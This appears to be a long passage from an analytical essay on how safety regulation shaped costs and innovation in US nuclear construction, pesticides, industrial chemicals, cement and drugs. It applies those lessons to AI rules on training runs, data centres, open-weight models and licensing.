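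That is probably too high. A plant that was still unfinished in 1979 had either started late, when costs were already higher, or fallen behind schedule. The plants finished after the accident therefore include more troubled projects, and would have cost more even without it. Costs also varied widely from plant to plant. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was finished after the accident, but its owner built it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt (in 2010 dollars), while the most expensive plants cost nearly $11,000.

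Still, some of the increase must have come from the timing of the new rules. IFP cites an estimate that the safety changes after the accident added 10 percent to the labour cost and 15 percent to the material cost of a new plant. If plants already under construction could have complied for close to that amount, the changes would barely have shown in the cost record.

### France, South Korea and Japan

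Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all ever built. Two of the three researchers worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. The institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their conclusion that the United States is an outlier and that rising costs are not inherent to the technology.

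| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (finished after Three Mile Island) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun in the 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun in 1972) | $1,760–2,060 (begun in 2008–13) |

(These are overnight costs per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, as Pielke reports them. He leaves out Japan's earliest imported reactors, which were very expensive, when he gives the range for the 1970s.)

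Koomey and colleagues reject the conclusion. They point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national nuclear utility and no independent auditor has checked them. They also object that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of what a plant really costs. (They complained too that the data were secret, but the institute now offers them for download.)

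The objection about South Korea is sound, so nobody should rely on the Korean decline. The objection about interest is right about the risk to investors, but it doesn't show that other countries did as badly as the United States. French and Korean builders were much faster than American ones in the late 1970s and 1980s, so counting interest would probably widen the gap between American costs and theirs.

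The French figures are also disputed. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler described the French programme as "negative learning by doing", meaning that costs rose as the French gained experience. Two years later the French national audit office released lower figures, which Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus used. Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, say that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and cut the interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. With those costs and the full interest included, the French reactors cost €106 billion instead of €73 billion.

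The missing costs add a lot to the total, but they make the trend steeper only if they fell mainly on the later plants. French costs rose far less than American ones on either set of figures. Pielke reports that the French built each of their 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, with only modest cost increases until they moved to more complicated designs.

France and Japan also had safety regulators, so safety rules alone aren't enough to produce an increase as large as the American one. But those countries differed from the United States in many other ways. For example, one national utility ordered all the plants in France, while dozens of American companies bought from four competing manufacturers.

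### How much of the increase came from safety rules?

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the American increase. It divides the cost of a plant into 61 accounts and follows each one from 1976 to 1987 for the same model of reactor. Indirect costs, which exclude the labour, materials and equipment that go into the plant itself, caused 72 percent of the increase. They include office engineering, supervision on site, temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

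Indirect costs include a lot of regulatory work, such as engineers analysing new requirements and inspectors documenting that workers had met them. At Diablo Canyon in California, when two parts got in each other's way, workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, wait for a new drawing and get it approved before they could move either part. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. But badly managed projects also need more supervisors, and the 72 percent includes both the cost of regulation and the cost of bad management.

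Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work, about 30 percent to research and design changes, and most of the rest to workers and managers becoming less productive for other reasons.

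People often misquote the 30 percent. IFP, for instance, applies it to whole plants from 1976 to 1988, but it covers a much longer period and only the containment building, which makes up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost. The figure could be too low or too high for the rest of the plant. The containment is the largest safety structure, so regulation may have mattered less for parts such as the turbine hall. But the 30 percent also leaves out some effects of regulation on the containment itself. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted new quality standards for pouring concrete under research and design, and safety was one reason for the redesign that made the steel shell five times thicker.

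The loss of productivity was dramatic. Between 1976 and 1987 the amount of concrete that workers installed per hour fell by half, and the amount of steel by 40 percent. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14 percent over the whole period of the study. In a 1980 study of nuclear building workers, they lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 hours redoing work. So they spent less time on rework than on waiting for things that a well-run site would have had ready. (A change in the rules can also cause the waiting, if it means that a new part has to be ordered.)

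The Energy Information Administration used a different method but also couldn't tell whether rule changes or bad management made slow projects expensive. It found that a 1 percent longer construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost. It also found that companies that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager. Both groups had the same federal regulator, so management must have mattered a great deal, unless the companies that managed their own projects were already more capable.

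Forsyth and colleagues hold the regulator responsible for 22 percent of the extra cost in their model. This depends on the debatable assumption that the regulator was to blame whenever builders started work with unfinished designs. At the other extreme, IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed to tighter regulation a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, which would be most of the total increase.

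These estimates cover different periods, which may partly explain why they differ. The rules were probably the main cause of the increase in the early 1970s, when regulators were adding requirements for whole categories of hazard that designers had ignored. Poor management and low productivity look at least as important for the later increase. I would not put an exact share on either cause, because changing rules also make a project much harder to manage.

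### Standard designs

If constant change was the problem, building the same plant repeatedly should have helped. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) found that standard designs reduced costs in both France and the United States, and that new designs increased them.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the four reactor designs that American companies built most often, and seem to have found that costs rose for all of them as more plants were built. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

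Both results can be true, because the first plant of each design faced the fewest rules. A standard plant begun in 1975 could be cheaper than other plants begun that year and still cost more than the first of its kind. The later plants also weren't really identical, because a standard design changes when the regulator changes the requirements or each buyer asks for something different. In 1984, South Korea started a programme to settle on one design and build it repeatedly.

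### Did American rules freeze reactor research?

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* makes the much bigger claim that American nuclear rules made new plants uneconomical and seem to have held back reactor research around the world, even though they applied only in the United States. As evidence, it says that countries building plants today still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

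A plausible mechanism is that manufacturers had less reason to develop new reactors once they expected to sell fewer in the United States, the largest market. The 1962 drug law may have affected British drug research in the same way.

But American companies had other reasons to stop ordering reactors. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had expected. By 1982 they had a third more generating capacity than they needed to meet peak demand, though they normally aimed for only a fifth more. Many had also become poor credit risks after years of inflation and heavy borrowing, and real interest rates rose sharply after 1981. Costly borrowing is especially bad for nuclear power because most of the money is spent before the plant sells any electricity. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, so the accident wasn't the only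 cause. Regulation could still have contributed to those earlier cancellations, since the rules had been tightening for years before the accident.

Cheap gas is a weaker explanation for the collapse in orders, because companies in the early 1980s expected gas to become more expensive. But low gas prices help explain why so few companies ordered reactors in the 2000s and 2010s, and why some closed plants that still worked.

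The age of reactor designs is weaker evidence than it seems, because "designed before 1970" describes only the basic type of reactor. Most cars still have piston engines in the same sense. Research continued in the United States. Westinghouse spent years developing the AP1000, a reactor that cools itself in an emergency without pumps or operators, and Eash-Gates and colleagues traced this work through patents and journal papers from 1970 to 2017. France, South Korea and China could have developed radically new reactors without the NRC's approval, but they mostly chose to repeat and improve familiar ones, which makes sense if new designs raise costs.

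A fall in nuclear patents wouldn't prove that regulation froze reactor research. Rules tightened, reactor orders nearly stopped and interest rates rose at about the same time, and any of these would reduce patenting. American regulation probably did slow the research by shrinking the biggest market, but "froze" is too strong, and nobody has separated the effect of the rules from the effect of weak demand.

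### Faster licences since 2024

Congress and the president have tried to speed up NRC licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and required the agency to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has become faster at reviewing reactors. It approved a larger version of NuScale's small reactor in May 2025. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about a year and a half after accepting the application, and it granted the construction permit in early 2026. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

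The deadline has the same risk as the FDA's deadlines, since drugs approved just before those deadlines later had more safety problems. It also does little about construction, which is the expensive part. The most recent new American plant, two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Pielke lists the causes that the US Department of Energy identified: parts that failed inspection and had to be redone, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and inexperienced workers. A 2009 NRC rule also contributed by requiring the containment to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP1000.

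Another part of Trump's order, more relevant to that problem, told the NRC to set strict limits on when it can demand design changes after construction has begun. Pielke similarly proposes a law that would allow such changes only if the regulator finds a substantial hazard. This would probably save a lot of money, but builders could finish plants with known faults just short of the threshold, and those plants would run for decades.

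### Training runs and data centres

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of such comparisons say that AI is digital, has many more uses and changes much faster. Hatz replies that finding out what does not carry over from nuclear technology to AI can also be useful. Most of the rework problem seems not to carry over.

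Developers train a model in months. If a new rule comes into force during training, they can usually comply afterwards by running more tests, adding filters or training the model further. A rule about training data would be the closest equivalent to making a nuclear builder tear out concrete. If a government banned certain biology papers from the data during a run, the developer might have to start again. A run at the American threshold costs roughly $225 million, so abandoning it two-thirds of the way through would waste $150 million of computing. The delay to the next model would hurt the developer more than losing that sum, which Anthropic earned in little more than a day in the second quarter of 2026.

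Data centres are more like power plants. They take years to plan and build with borrowed money, and they earn nothing until they open. Suppose a developer has spent $40 billion on a data centre, including $25 billion on chips, when a new security rule delays the opening by three months. At 8 percent, the extra interest is about $780 million. If the chips are useful for five years, the developer also loses $1.25 billion worth of their working life, a cost that nuclear plants barely face. Developers' non-cancellable computing contracts also make delays expensive.

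Data centres are still easier to alter than reactors. They consist largely of mass-produced equipment in repeated rows, which the owner can move or rent to someone else. Current AI safety laws apply to models, so a change in the law rarely requires rebuilding anything. The rules most likely to affect a half-built data centre concern electricity, the environment or protecting models from theft.

An AI regulator can also let developers finish a model under the old rules and apply the new ones to its successor, which will usually arrive within a year. The NRC didn't have this option, because a plant finished under the old rules would operate with the old design for forty years or more.

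## Large firms, small firms and older products: chemicals and pesticides

American nuclear regulators applied new rules to half-finished plants, but regulators of chemicals and factories have often exempted whatever already existed when a rule took effect. Economists call this grandfathering. It avoids expensive rework but gives old products an advantage over new ones. Compliance costs can also favour large firms over small ones. People who say that AI regulation would mainly protect today's leading firms rely on one or both of these effects.

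### Small markets and exempt rivals

A safety test costs about the same however well the product sells. Suppose a company spends R on research and C on required tests, and keeps a share m of each dollar of sales after paying for production. To break even, the product's lifetime sales must reach

(R + C) / m

If research on a pesticide costs $30 million and the company keeps half of its sales revenue, the product has to sell $60 million. Add $20 million of tests and it has to sell $100 million. A corn herbicide with expected sales of $1 billion easily survives the rule. A product for carrots with expected sales of $80 million was worth developing before the rule and isn't afterwards. (This ignores discounting and failed projects, which would raise both thresholds.)

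In this example, a firm's ability to recover the cost depends on the size of the market, not the size of the firm. A small company with a good corn herbicide pays the same $20 million as a large one and can earn it back from the same farmers, provided it can raise the money. Large firms have an advantage if they can sell the product in more countries, or if the cost is shared across products, as with a compliance department that can handle ten products almost as easily as two.

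A safety test can discourage or encourage a new product, depending on whether older products are exempt, or "grandfathered." Suppose a new, cleaner solvent would earn $10 million and cost $7 million to develop. If only new solvents need a $5 million test, the total cost rises to $12 million and nobody develops it. If the old solvent has to pass the test too, and its maker withdraws it because it would fail, the new solvent picks up the old one's customers and earns $15 million, so it is worth developing.

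### American pesticides after 1972

Until 1970, American regulators mainly checked that a pesticide worked and that its label warned of short-term poisoning. A 1972 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to also examine long-term effects on people and harm to fish and wildlife. By the 1990s, a company might have to run up to seventy kinds of test on a new product. Old pesticides also had to meet the new standards eventually, so any grandfathering was temporary.

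*Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, 1998) reports that health and environmental testing rose from 14 to 47 percent of the industry's research spending between 1970 and 1989, and the time needed to develop a product rose from seven years to eleven. Companies registered 46 new pesticides in 1972–76 and 30 in 1985–89.

New registrations for minor crops, such as vegetables, fell from 62 to 15, while those for corn and other major crops hardly changed. (One pesticide can serve several crops, which is presumably why 62 is more than 46.) The break-even formula predicts this difference, which is the clearest sign in the data that fixed costs contributed to the decline. If chemists had simply run out of ideas, registrations for major crops should have fallen too.

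Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo followed the twenty largest pesticide firms from 1972 to 1991 to estimate how regulation affected the total number of new pesticides. They adjusted for each firm's research spending and market share, and the industry's growth. Their preferred measure of regulation was the EPA's estimate of what the required tests cost. A 10 percent rise in that cost was associated with about 20 percent fewer new pesticides. For two other measures, testing's share of research spending and the number of EPA pesticide staff, the same rise was associated with 15 and 16 percent fewer, respectively.

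These effects are surprisingly large. The EPA estimated that the required tests became about twice as expensive after 1972. If the 20 percent figure were right and nothing else had changed, that doubling would have eliminated about three-quarters of new pesticides, but the number fell by only a third. Growing research budgets could explain part of the difference. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 3 to about 30 percent fewer products.

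A deeper problem is that every firm faced the same rules in the same year. The study has 388 observations of firms, but its estimate of the effect of regulation depends on comparing earlier years with later ones, so anything else that gradually got worse could be mistaken for an effect of regulation. For instance, the market was filling up, with herbicide sales nearly quadrupling between 1966 and 1976 but growing by only 5 percent between 1982 and 1992. When Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo split the study period in two, the effect of regulation was statistically significant only in the first half. They also cite a much smaller estimate from 1982, in which longer development times reduced registrations by 7 to 9 percent.

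Regulation almost certainly reduced the number of new pesticides, since it took up nearly half the research budget. Companies would have done some of the testing anyway, because farmers have some concern for their own safety. But the estimate that a 10 percent rise in cost reduces the number of new pesticides by 20 percent is probably too high.

### Were the new pesticides less toxic?

The best argument for the rules is that they changed which pesticides companies developed. Without rules, companies had little commercial reason to make pesticides safer. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo cite a study of herbicide purchases in which farmers responded about twenty times as strongly to effectiveness as to safety for users or for water. Highly effective pesticides also tend to be toxic, because they work by interfering with living things.

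| New pesticides | 1972–76 | 1985–89 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 30 |
| With at least one toxic effect | 27 (59%) | 18 (60%) |
| Toxic to people in the long term | 6 (13%) | 1 (3%) |
| Highly toxic in the short term | 7 (15%) | 7 (23%) |
| Toxic to fish or wildlife | 18 (39%) | 12 (40%) |

(The counts are from Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo. The percentages are shares of all new pesticides in the period.)

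According to the text of the study, the share "of new pesticides" with long-term toxicity fell from 22 to 6 percent. Those figures match the counts only as shares of the products with some toxic effect, 6 of 27 and 1 of 18. As shares of all new pesticides, they are 13 and 3 percent. The share falls on either measure, but the comparison is based on a total of seven products with long-term toxicity. The yearly data also have oddities, such as seven toxic products but only four registrations in 1973.

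The raw counts show improvement only in long-term toxicity. The share of new products that harmed fish or wildlife stayed at about 40 percent, although the 1972 law specifically required the EPA to look for such harm.

The case that regulation made new pesticides safer overall therefore depends on a regression that adjusts for research spending, farm prices and other factors. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo conclude from it that a 10 percent rise in regulatory cost, about $1.5 million per pesticide, cuts the number of more toxic new products by 5 percent. When they use the EPA's cost estimates instead of actual testing expenditure, the shift towards less toxic products is about 10 percent.

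The 5 percent describes the change in the mix of products, because the regression explains the share that is less toxic. The fall in the total number is additional. If a 10 percent rise in cost reduces the number of new pesticides by 15 percent and also shifts the mix by 5 percent, the number of more toxic ones falls by about 19 percent, and farmers lose some of the less toxic ones too.

This result is based on only 18 yearly observations. Each is a four-year average, so neighbouring observations mostly contain the same products. That leaves roughly four or five separate periods from which to estimate the effects of several factors at once. The direction of the effect is plausible, since companies drop candidates they expect to fail the tests, but I would not rely on its size.

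*Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1995), an earlier version of the study, estimates that changing the toxicity of one new pesticide cost the industry about $29 million in testing. Whether that was worth the money depends on how much harm the more toxic pesticide would have done, which the study doesn't measure.

### Which pesticide companies left

The number of companies doing pesticide research in the United States fell from 33 in 1972 to 19 in 1989. *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice* (1994) splits them by worldwide pesticide sales. The number of smaller firms fell from 16 to 6, and the number of larger firms fell from 17 to 13.

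They estimate that one small company left for every 3 percent rise in regulatory costs. Their regression measures these costs as testing's share of research spending, so 3 percent here means three percentage points, for example a rise from 20 to 23 percent. By the same measure, one large company left for every rise of about seven points.

"Small" is a little misleading here, because the small group included the pesticide businesses of Mobil, an oil giant, and PPG, a large maker of glass and paint. Those parent companies could afford a few million dollars of tests. They probably sold their pesticide businesses because sales were too low to justify the expense, while the buyers could spread it over more products and countries. Foreign companies' share of the American market rose from 18 to 43 percent over the same period. The buyers tended to have large worldwide sales but a fairly small American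 business, which suggests that they wanted access to the American market rather than control of it.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that regulation was the only cause. There were still 36 firms in 1979, seven years after the stricter law, and most of the decline came after 1982, when American farming was in a slump. The value of farmland fell from $304 billion to $215 billion between 1982 and 1989. The regression adjusts for this, but with 18 years of data it can't separate the effects of regulation and the slump very well.

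Sales also did not become much more concentrated, even though so many firms left. The four largest companies had 50 percent of the market in 1972, 37 percent in 1982 and 48 percent in 1989. Within both herbicides and insecticides, the top four's share fell. Regulation can drive out many small firms without giving the remaining firms much more power over prices, if those that leave sold little and those that remain compete in more parts of the market.

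### Old and new chemicals in America and Europe

The clearest case of grandfathering is the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new substance, and the agency had 90 days to object. Tens of thousands of substances already in use could stay on the market without review, and the EPA needed evidence of a possible risk before it could demand tests. The law did not require standard tests for new substances either, so they were disadvantaged mainly by the delay and the chance of an objection.

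Europe's earlier rules favoured old substances more strongly. From 1981, a company had to test any new substance it planned to sell in quantities of 10 kilograms or more a year, while about 100,000 existing substances were exempt. A manufacturer could avoid the tests by finding a new use for an existing substance.

The European Union replaced these rules with REACH, which took effect in 2007. REACH requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data, whether the substance is old or new. The deadlines for old substances ran until 2018. REACH thus relaxed the rules for new substances sold in small amounts but imposed a large new cost on makers of old ones. Companies that register the same substance have to share data from animal tests, so a small producer doesn't have to repeat a study that a large one has already paid for.

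A 2016 reform in the United States partly reduced the advantage of older chemicals by requiring the EPA to start reviewing existing substances, beginning with those that seemed most risky. But it also increased the burden on new chemicals, because the agency now had to reach a decision on each one before manufacture could begin. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency did not object. The 1962 drug law made much the same change to the FDA's sixty-day rule.

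A Senate committee argued in 2026 that the review of new chemicals is "both uncertain and costly" and discourages companies from developing them, according to IHMM (2026), an institute that certifies managers of hazardous materials. That could well be right, but it is an assertion in a summary of a bill, and the effect is hard to measure. The obvious method is to count notifications of new substances, but companies notify some substances they never produce. Comparing these counts between America and Europe is even less reliable, because the two systems had different minimum quantities and required notice at different stages. REACH registrations don't help much, since most of them are for old substances.

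Congress has considered changing the law again. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that the House draft would speed up decisions on new chemicals and change the criteria for regulating old ones. The Senate draft deals mainly with new chemicals. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees only until December 11, 2026. The fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals programme, so losing them would probably slow reviews. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but was unlikely to change much else.

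The Brussels Times reported in August 2026 that no major changes to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, were likely soon (*EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor*).

### Cement makers that gained from a rule

Rules that are stricter for new factories than for old ones can make the owners of old factories richer. Ryan (2012) studied this in the American cement industry in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*. Cement is heavy and cheap, so plants mostly sell within about 200 miles. A typical regional market has only about four firms, so one newcomer makes a big difference to competition.

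In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Existing cement plants had to get operating permits, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million each. New plants also needed a separate environmental certification, at a similar extra cost. Firms entered regional markets 15 times in the decade before the amendments and 4 times in the decade after.

Ryan modelled firms' decisions to enter, expand or leave, and inferred the cost of entry from their behaviour. The average cost of entry rose by 22 percent after 1990, from about $183 million to $223 million. In a simulated market that already had two firms, this increase raised cement prices by about 1.4 percent and the larger firm's profits by 6 percent, or $33 million. The extra profit exceeded the cost of the permits, so the rule left the larger firm better off, although a conventional estimate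 of compliance costs would have shown a loss.

He estimates that the amendments cost at least $810 million nationwide in lost consumer benefits and profits. The often-quoted upper figure of $3.2 billion assumes that the whole industry had to start again from nothing, and he gives it little weight. Neither figure counts the benefits of cleaner air. The $33 million and $810 million estimates are both imprecise enough that the usual margin of error just includes zero.

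The estimated cost of entry rose by about $40 million, although certification cost only $5 million to $10 million. Delay and the risk of refusal may account for the rest. But the estimate is based on how few firms entered, so it would also include the effect of anything else that kept them away after 1990. However, cement prices fell through most of the 1980s and recovered after 1993, which should have attracted more newcomers in the 1990s than in the 1980s. The rule probably deterred entry, though perhaps less than the 22 percent estimate implies.

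Power stations are the other well-known case. Since 1977, American companies have needed costly permits to build a new plant or substantially modify an old one, while an unmodified old plant can keep running without one. This gives owners a reason to patch up an old plant instead of replacing it. Ryan notes that the EPA itself believes these permits changed investment in power plants and refineries. In a 1993 study of 44 electricity companies, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants had led the companies to keep old ones longer, but the study found no statistically significant increase in pollution as a result.

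### Small drug firms and familiar applicants

The studies of the 1962 drug law found that innovation became more concentrated in large firms, but they could not show whether productivity had fallen at different rates in large and small firms. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, examined this directly. Like the earlier work by Grabowski and colleagues, the study used Britain as the comparison and has the same weaknesses. Thomas found "devastating" falls in research productivity at smaller American firms and quite moderate falls at the largest. The largest firms apparently benefited overall, because the sales they gained from weaker competition outweighed their losses from lower productivity.

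Large firms also got their drugs approved faster. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including ones the agency hadn't approved. They found that between 30 and 55 percent of the large firms' advantage came from familiarity, meaning that the FDA had already dealt with many of their applications. Another part came about because large firms were more often first to treat a disease, and patients' groups press hardest for approval of a first treatment. The researchers found no consistent sign that political influence, the usual suspicion, mattered.

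A regulator has less to check when it knows how a company runs its trials, so favoring familiar firms isn't corruption and may be sensible. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that, in theory, a familiar firm can have an advantage even if its safety record is slightly worse than average, because the regulator is less uncertain about it. A newcomer can't overcome that advantage by doing better science. The finding also fits the evidence from medical devices, where inexperienced firms gained most from lighter review.

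### French employment rules and European privacy law

Lawmakers often exempt small firms to protect them. An exemption helps a firm while it is small but makes growing less attractive, as the French rules that begin at 50 employees show. Aghion and colleagues calculate that these rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit. Nearly all of the 5.7 percent loss of innovation comes from firms above a certain size innovating less, or from firms holding back before they reach the threshold. Little of it comes from fewer firms starting up.

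Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, mostly applies to firms of every size, and its effects went beyond the app market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

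By the end of 2018, though, both changes had largely disappeared, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. A rule's early effects can therefore be a poor guide to its lasting ones. Websites seem to have dropped the suppliers they were least sure about, then taken many back once it was clear how regulators would behave.

Large suppliers gained partly because of cost, but websites that feared fines may also have trusted famous suppliers more than unknown ones to obey the law. The same could happen in AI if businesses that buy models are liable for what the models do.

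### Could AI rules protect the leaders?

Nick Gillespie argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in June 2026 that safety rules would favor large AI companies over small ones. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who said in 2018 that "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a new company might struggle. The history of pesticides, drugs and cement partly supports this argument. But it depends on compliance costs being large relative to the other costs of entering the business, and in frontier AI they currently aren't.

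The illustrative compliance cost of $20 million was about 0.9 percent of the research computing budget of the smallest developer likely to train a model above the American compute threshold. Testing took 47 percent of research spending in pesticides, a share that would be about $1 billion a year for this AI developer. A rule would have to cost the developer about $500 million a year to raise its costs by as much as entry costs rose in cement. Even before the first state law took effect, only a handful of developers had enough chips to lead the field.

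Developers just below a threshold might try to stay there, as French firms do. A developer that planned to use 5 percent more computation than the threshold could trim the training run and avoid the $20 million. It would lose very little capability, so this would hardly affect progress. A developer that wants to catch up with the leaders can't avoid the $20 million this way, because it needs far more computation than the threshold.

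A company's attitude to a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule protects it from competition. Anthropic supported all three state laws, which critics can interpret as self-interest. But industry pressure helped remove the audit requirement from New York's law, which would be surprising if audits kept competitors out. Cement makers fought the 1990 amendments in court, even though Ryan estimates that the amendments made the largest of them richer. Companies may oppose rules that benefit them because they misjudge their interests or dislike inspections.

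The cost of audits alone is unlikely to entrench the leading companies. A $5 million annual audit would equal about 0.2 percent of the smallest covered developer's research computing budget. A shortage of qualified auditors could matter more, because the leading companies might book them all and leave a new developer unable to comply on time.

Open-weight models are a more serious concern. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it without the developer's help. Once a company has published the weights, it can't change or withdraw the model if a regulator asks, as it could if it had kept the model on its own servers. So if a law let the government reverse a release, as Amodei proposes, the regulator might refuse to let developers publish the weights of any model it might later want to withdraw. If reviews kept open models off the market for an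 extra six months, the leading companies could charge a premium for being ahead for six months longer. Making generic drugs hard to approve has a similar effect.

Current laws don't go that far, and the EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. A stricter law would create an unusual kind of grandfathering, because people could keep using the open models they had already downloaded. A new model with better safeguards would then have to pass a test that didn't apply to its older, free competitor. Grandfathering matters much less for models that stay on the developer's servers, since customers usually replace them within months.

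Licensing has the most potential to protect the leading developers, mainly because newcomers might wait longer for approval. If a regulator approved models one by one, it would soon know the leading developers well and might review their models faster, as the FDA did with large drug companies. The model in the earlier example earns $100 million a month until a rival replaces it. If a newcomer waits three months for approval and an established developer waits one, the newcomer loses an extra $200 million. That is far more than any current compliance duty costs, and nearly as much as the cost of a training run at the American threshold.

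A regulator could reduce this advantage by publishing what it expects from applicants, which shortened reviews of medical devices, and by letting newcomers reuse test methods that the leaders have already paid to develop. A law that automatically licensed existing developers but made new ones qualify would increase it. The burden would then depend on when a developer entered the market rather than on how dangerous its models were, much like the extra certification for new cement plants.

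## How regulation changes what gets researched

Grandfathering and licensing affect which companies do research, but rules can also change what those companies work on. Long survival trials steered drug companies towards late-stage cancers, for example, and American pesticide rules may have steered chemists towards less toxic compounds. An AI rule might lead developers to do more research on safety and less on making models more powerful, or it might just lead them to do more research on passing tests.

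### Why research follows prices and rules

John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something firms use becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or do without it. Economists call this induced innovation. A safety rule has a similar effect, because it puts a cost on something that used to be free, such as releasing sulphur from a chimney.

Suppose a carmaker has 80 engineers working on petrol engines and 20 on batteries. It chose that split because moving an engineer either way wouldn't have raised its profits. Then a new fuel tax leads some customers to buy electric cars instead. An invention that makes batteries 5 percent cheaper is now worth more to the company, because the company will sell more batteries, and a better petrol engine is worth less. The company moves engineers to batteries until moving another one would no longer raise its profits, perhaps with 65 on petrol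 engines and 35 on batteries.

The shift tends to reinforce itself, an effect economists call path dependence. After a few years the battery group has more results to build on, so its next invention comes more easily. If the government later abolishes the tax, some of the engineers may keep working on batteries because the company has become good at them.

The company doesn't have to cut its petrol research. It could hire 15 new battery engineers and keep the other 80 on their current work. New research "crowds out" old research only if it takes people or money away from it. A rule that leads to more safety research therefore slows other work if it moves researchers away from that work, but not if it only adds new research.

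### Which improvements a rule rewards

If the law requires coal plants to remove sulphur dioxide with a particular scrubber, an inventor can profit by making that scrubber cheaper. The inventor couldn't profit from a different device that does the same job for half the price, because the plants can't legally use it instead.

A performance standard requiring 90 percent removal fixes this problem, but a device that removes 95 percent is still worth no more to the plant than one that removes 90 percent.

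Now suppose the plant has to pay $100 for each ton it emits. Going from 90 to 95 percent removal saves it 2,500 tons, or $250,000 a year, so it will pay extra for the better device. In general, the yearly value of an improvement is

P × S × (e₂ − e₁)

where P is the price per ton, S is the amount of pollution before cleaning, and e₁ and e₂ are the shares that the old and new devices remove. Under a fixed standard, P is in effect zero for every ton beyond the standard.

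It can even be negative. If regulators respond to a better scrubber by requiring it everywhere, a power company that helps to develop one has bought itself a stricter rule. Economists call this the ratchet effect. (A company that sells scrubbers has the opposite interest, because a stricter rule brings it customers.)

### Sulphur scrubbers before and after 1990

American sulphur rules are a good test of this theory because they changed from a fixed requirement to a price. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. Congress wanted to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, whose customers could otherwise have switched to cleaner coal. The 1990 amendments replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could sell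 any permits they didn't use.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that inventors did not become more active after 1990, although in theory they should have. Patents on sulphur control, as a share of all American patents, peaked long before 1990 and didn't recover afterwards.

Popp then matched the patents with data on 180 scrubbers that started operating between 1973 and 1997, to estimate how much each period's patents increased the share of sulphur that new scrubbers removed.

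| Patents granted in | Patents per year | Improvement in removal from one year's patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–78 | 75 | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1979–91 | 71 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 1992–97 | 66 | 1.58 percentage points |

(Each figure for improvement is the effect four years after the patents were granted.)

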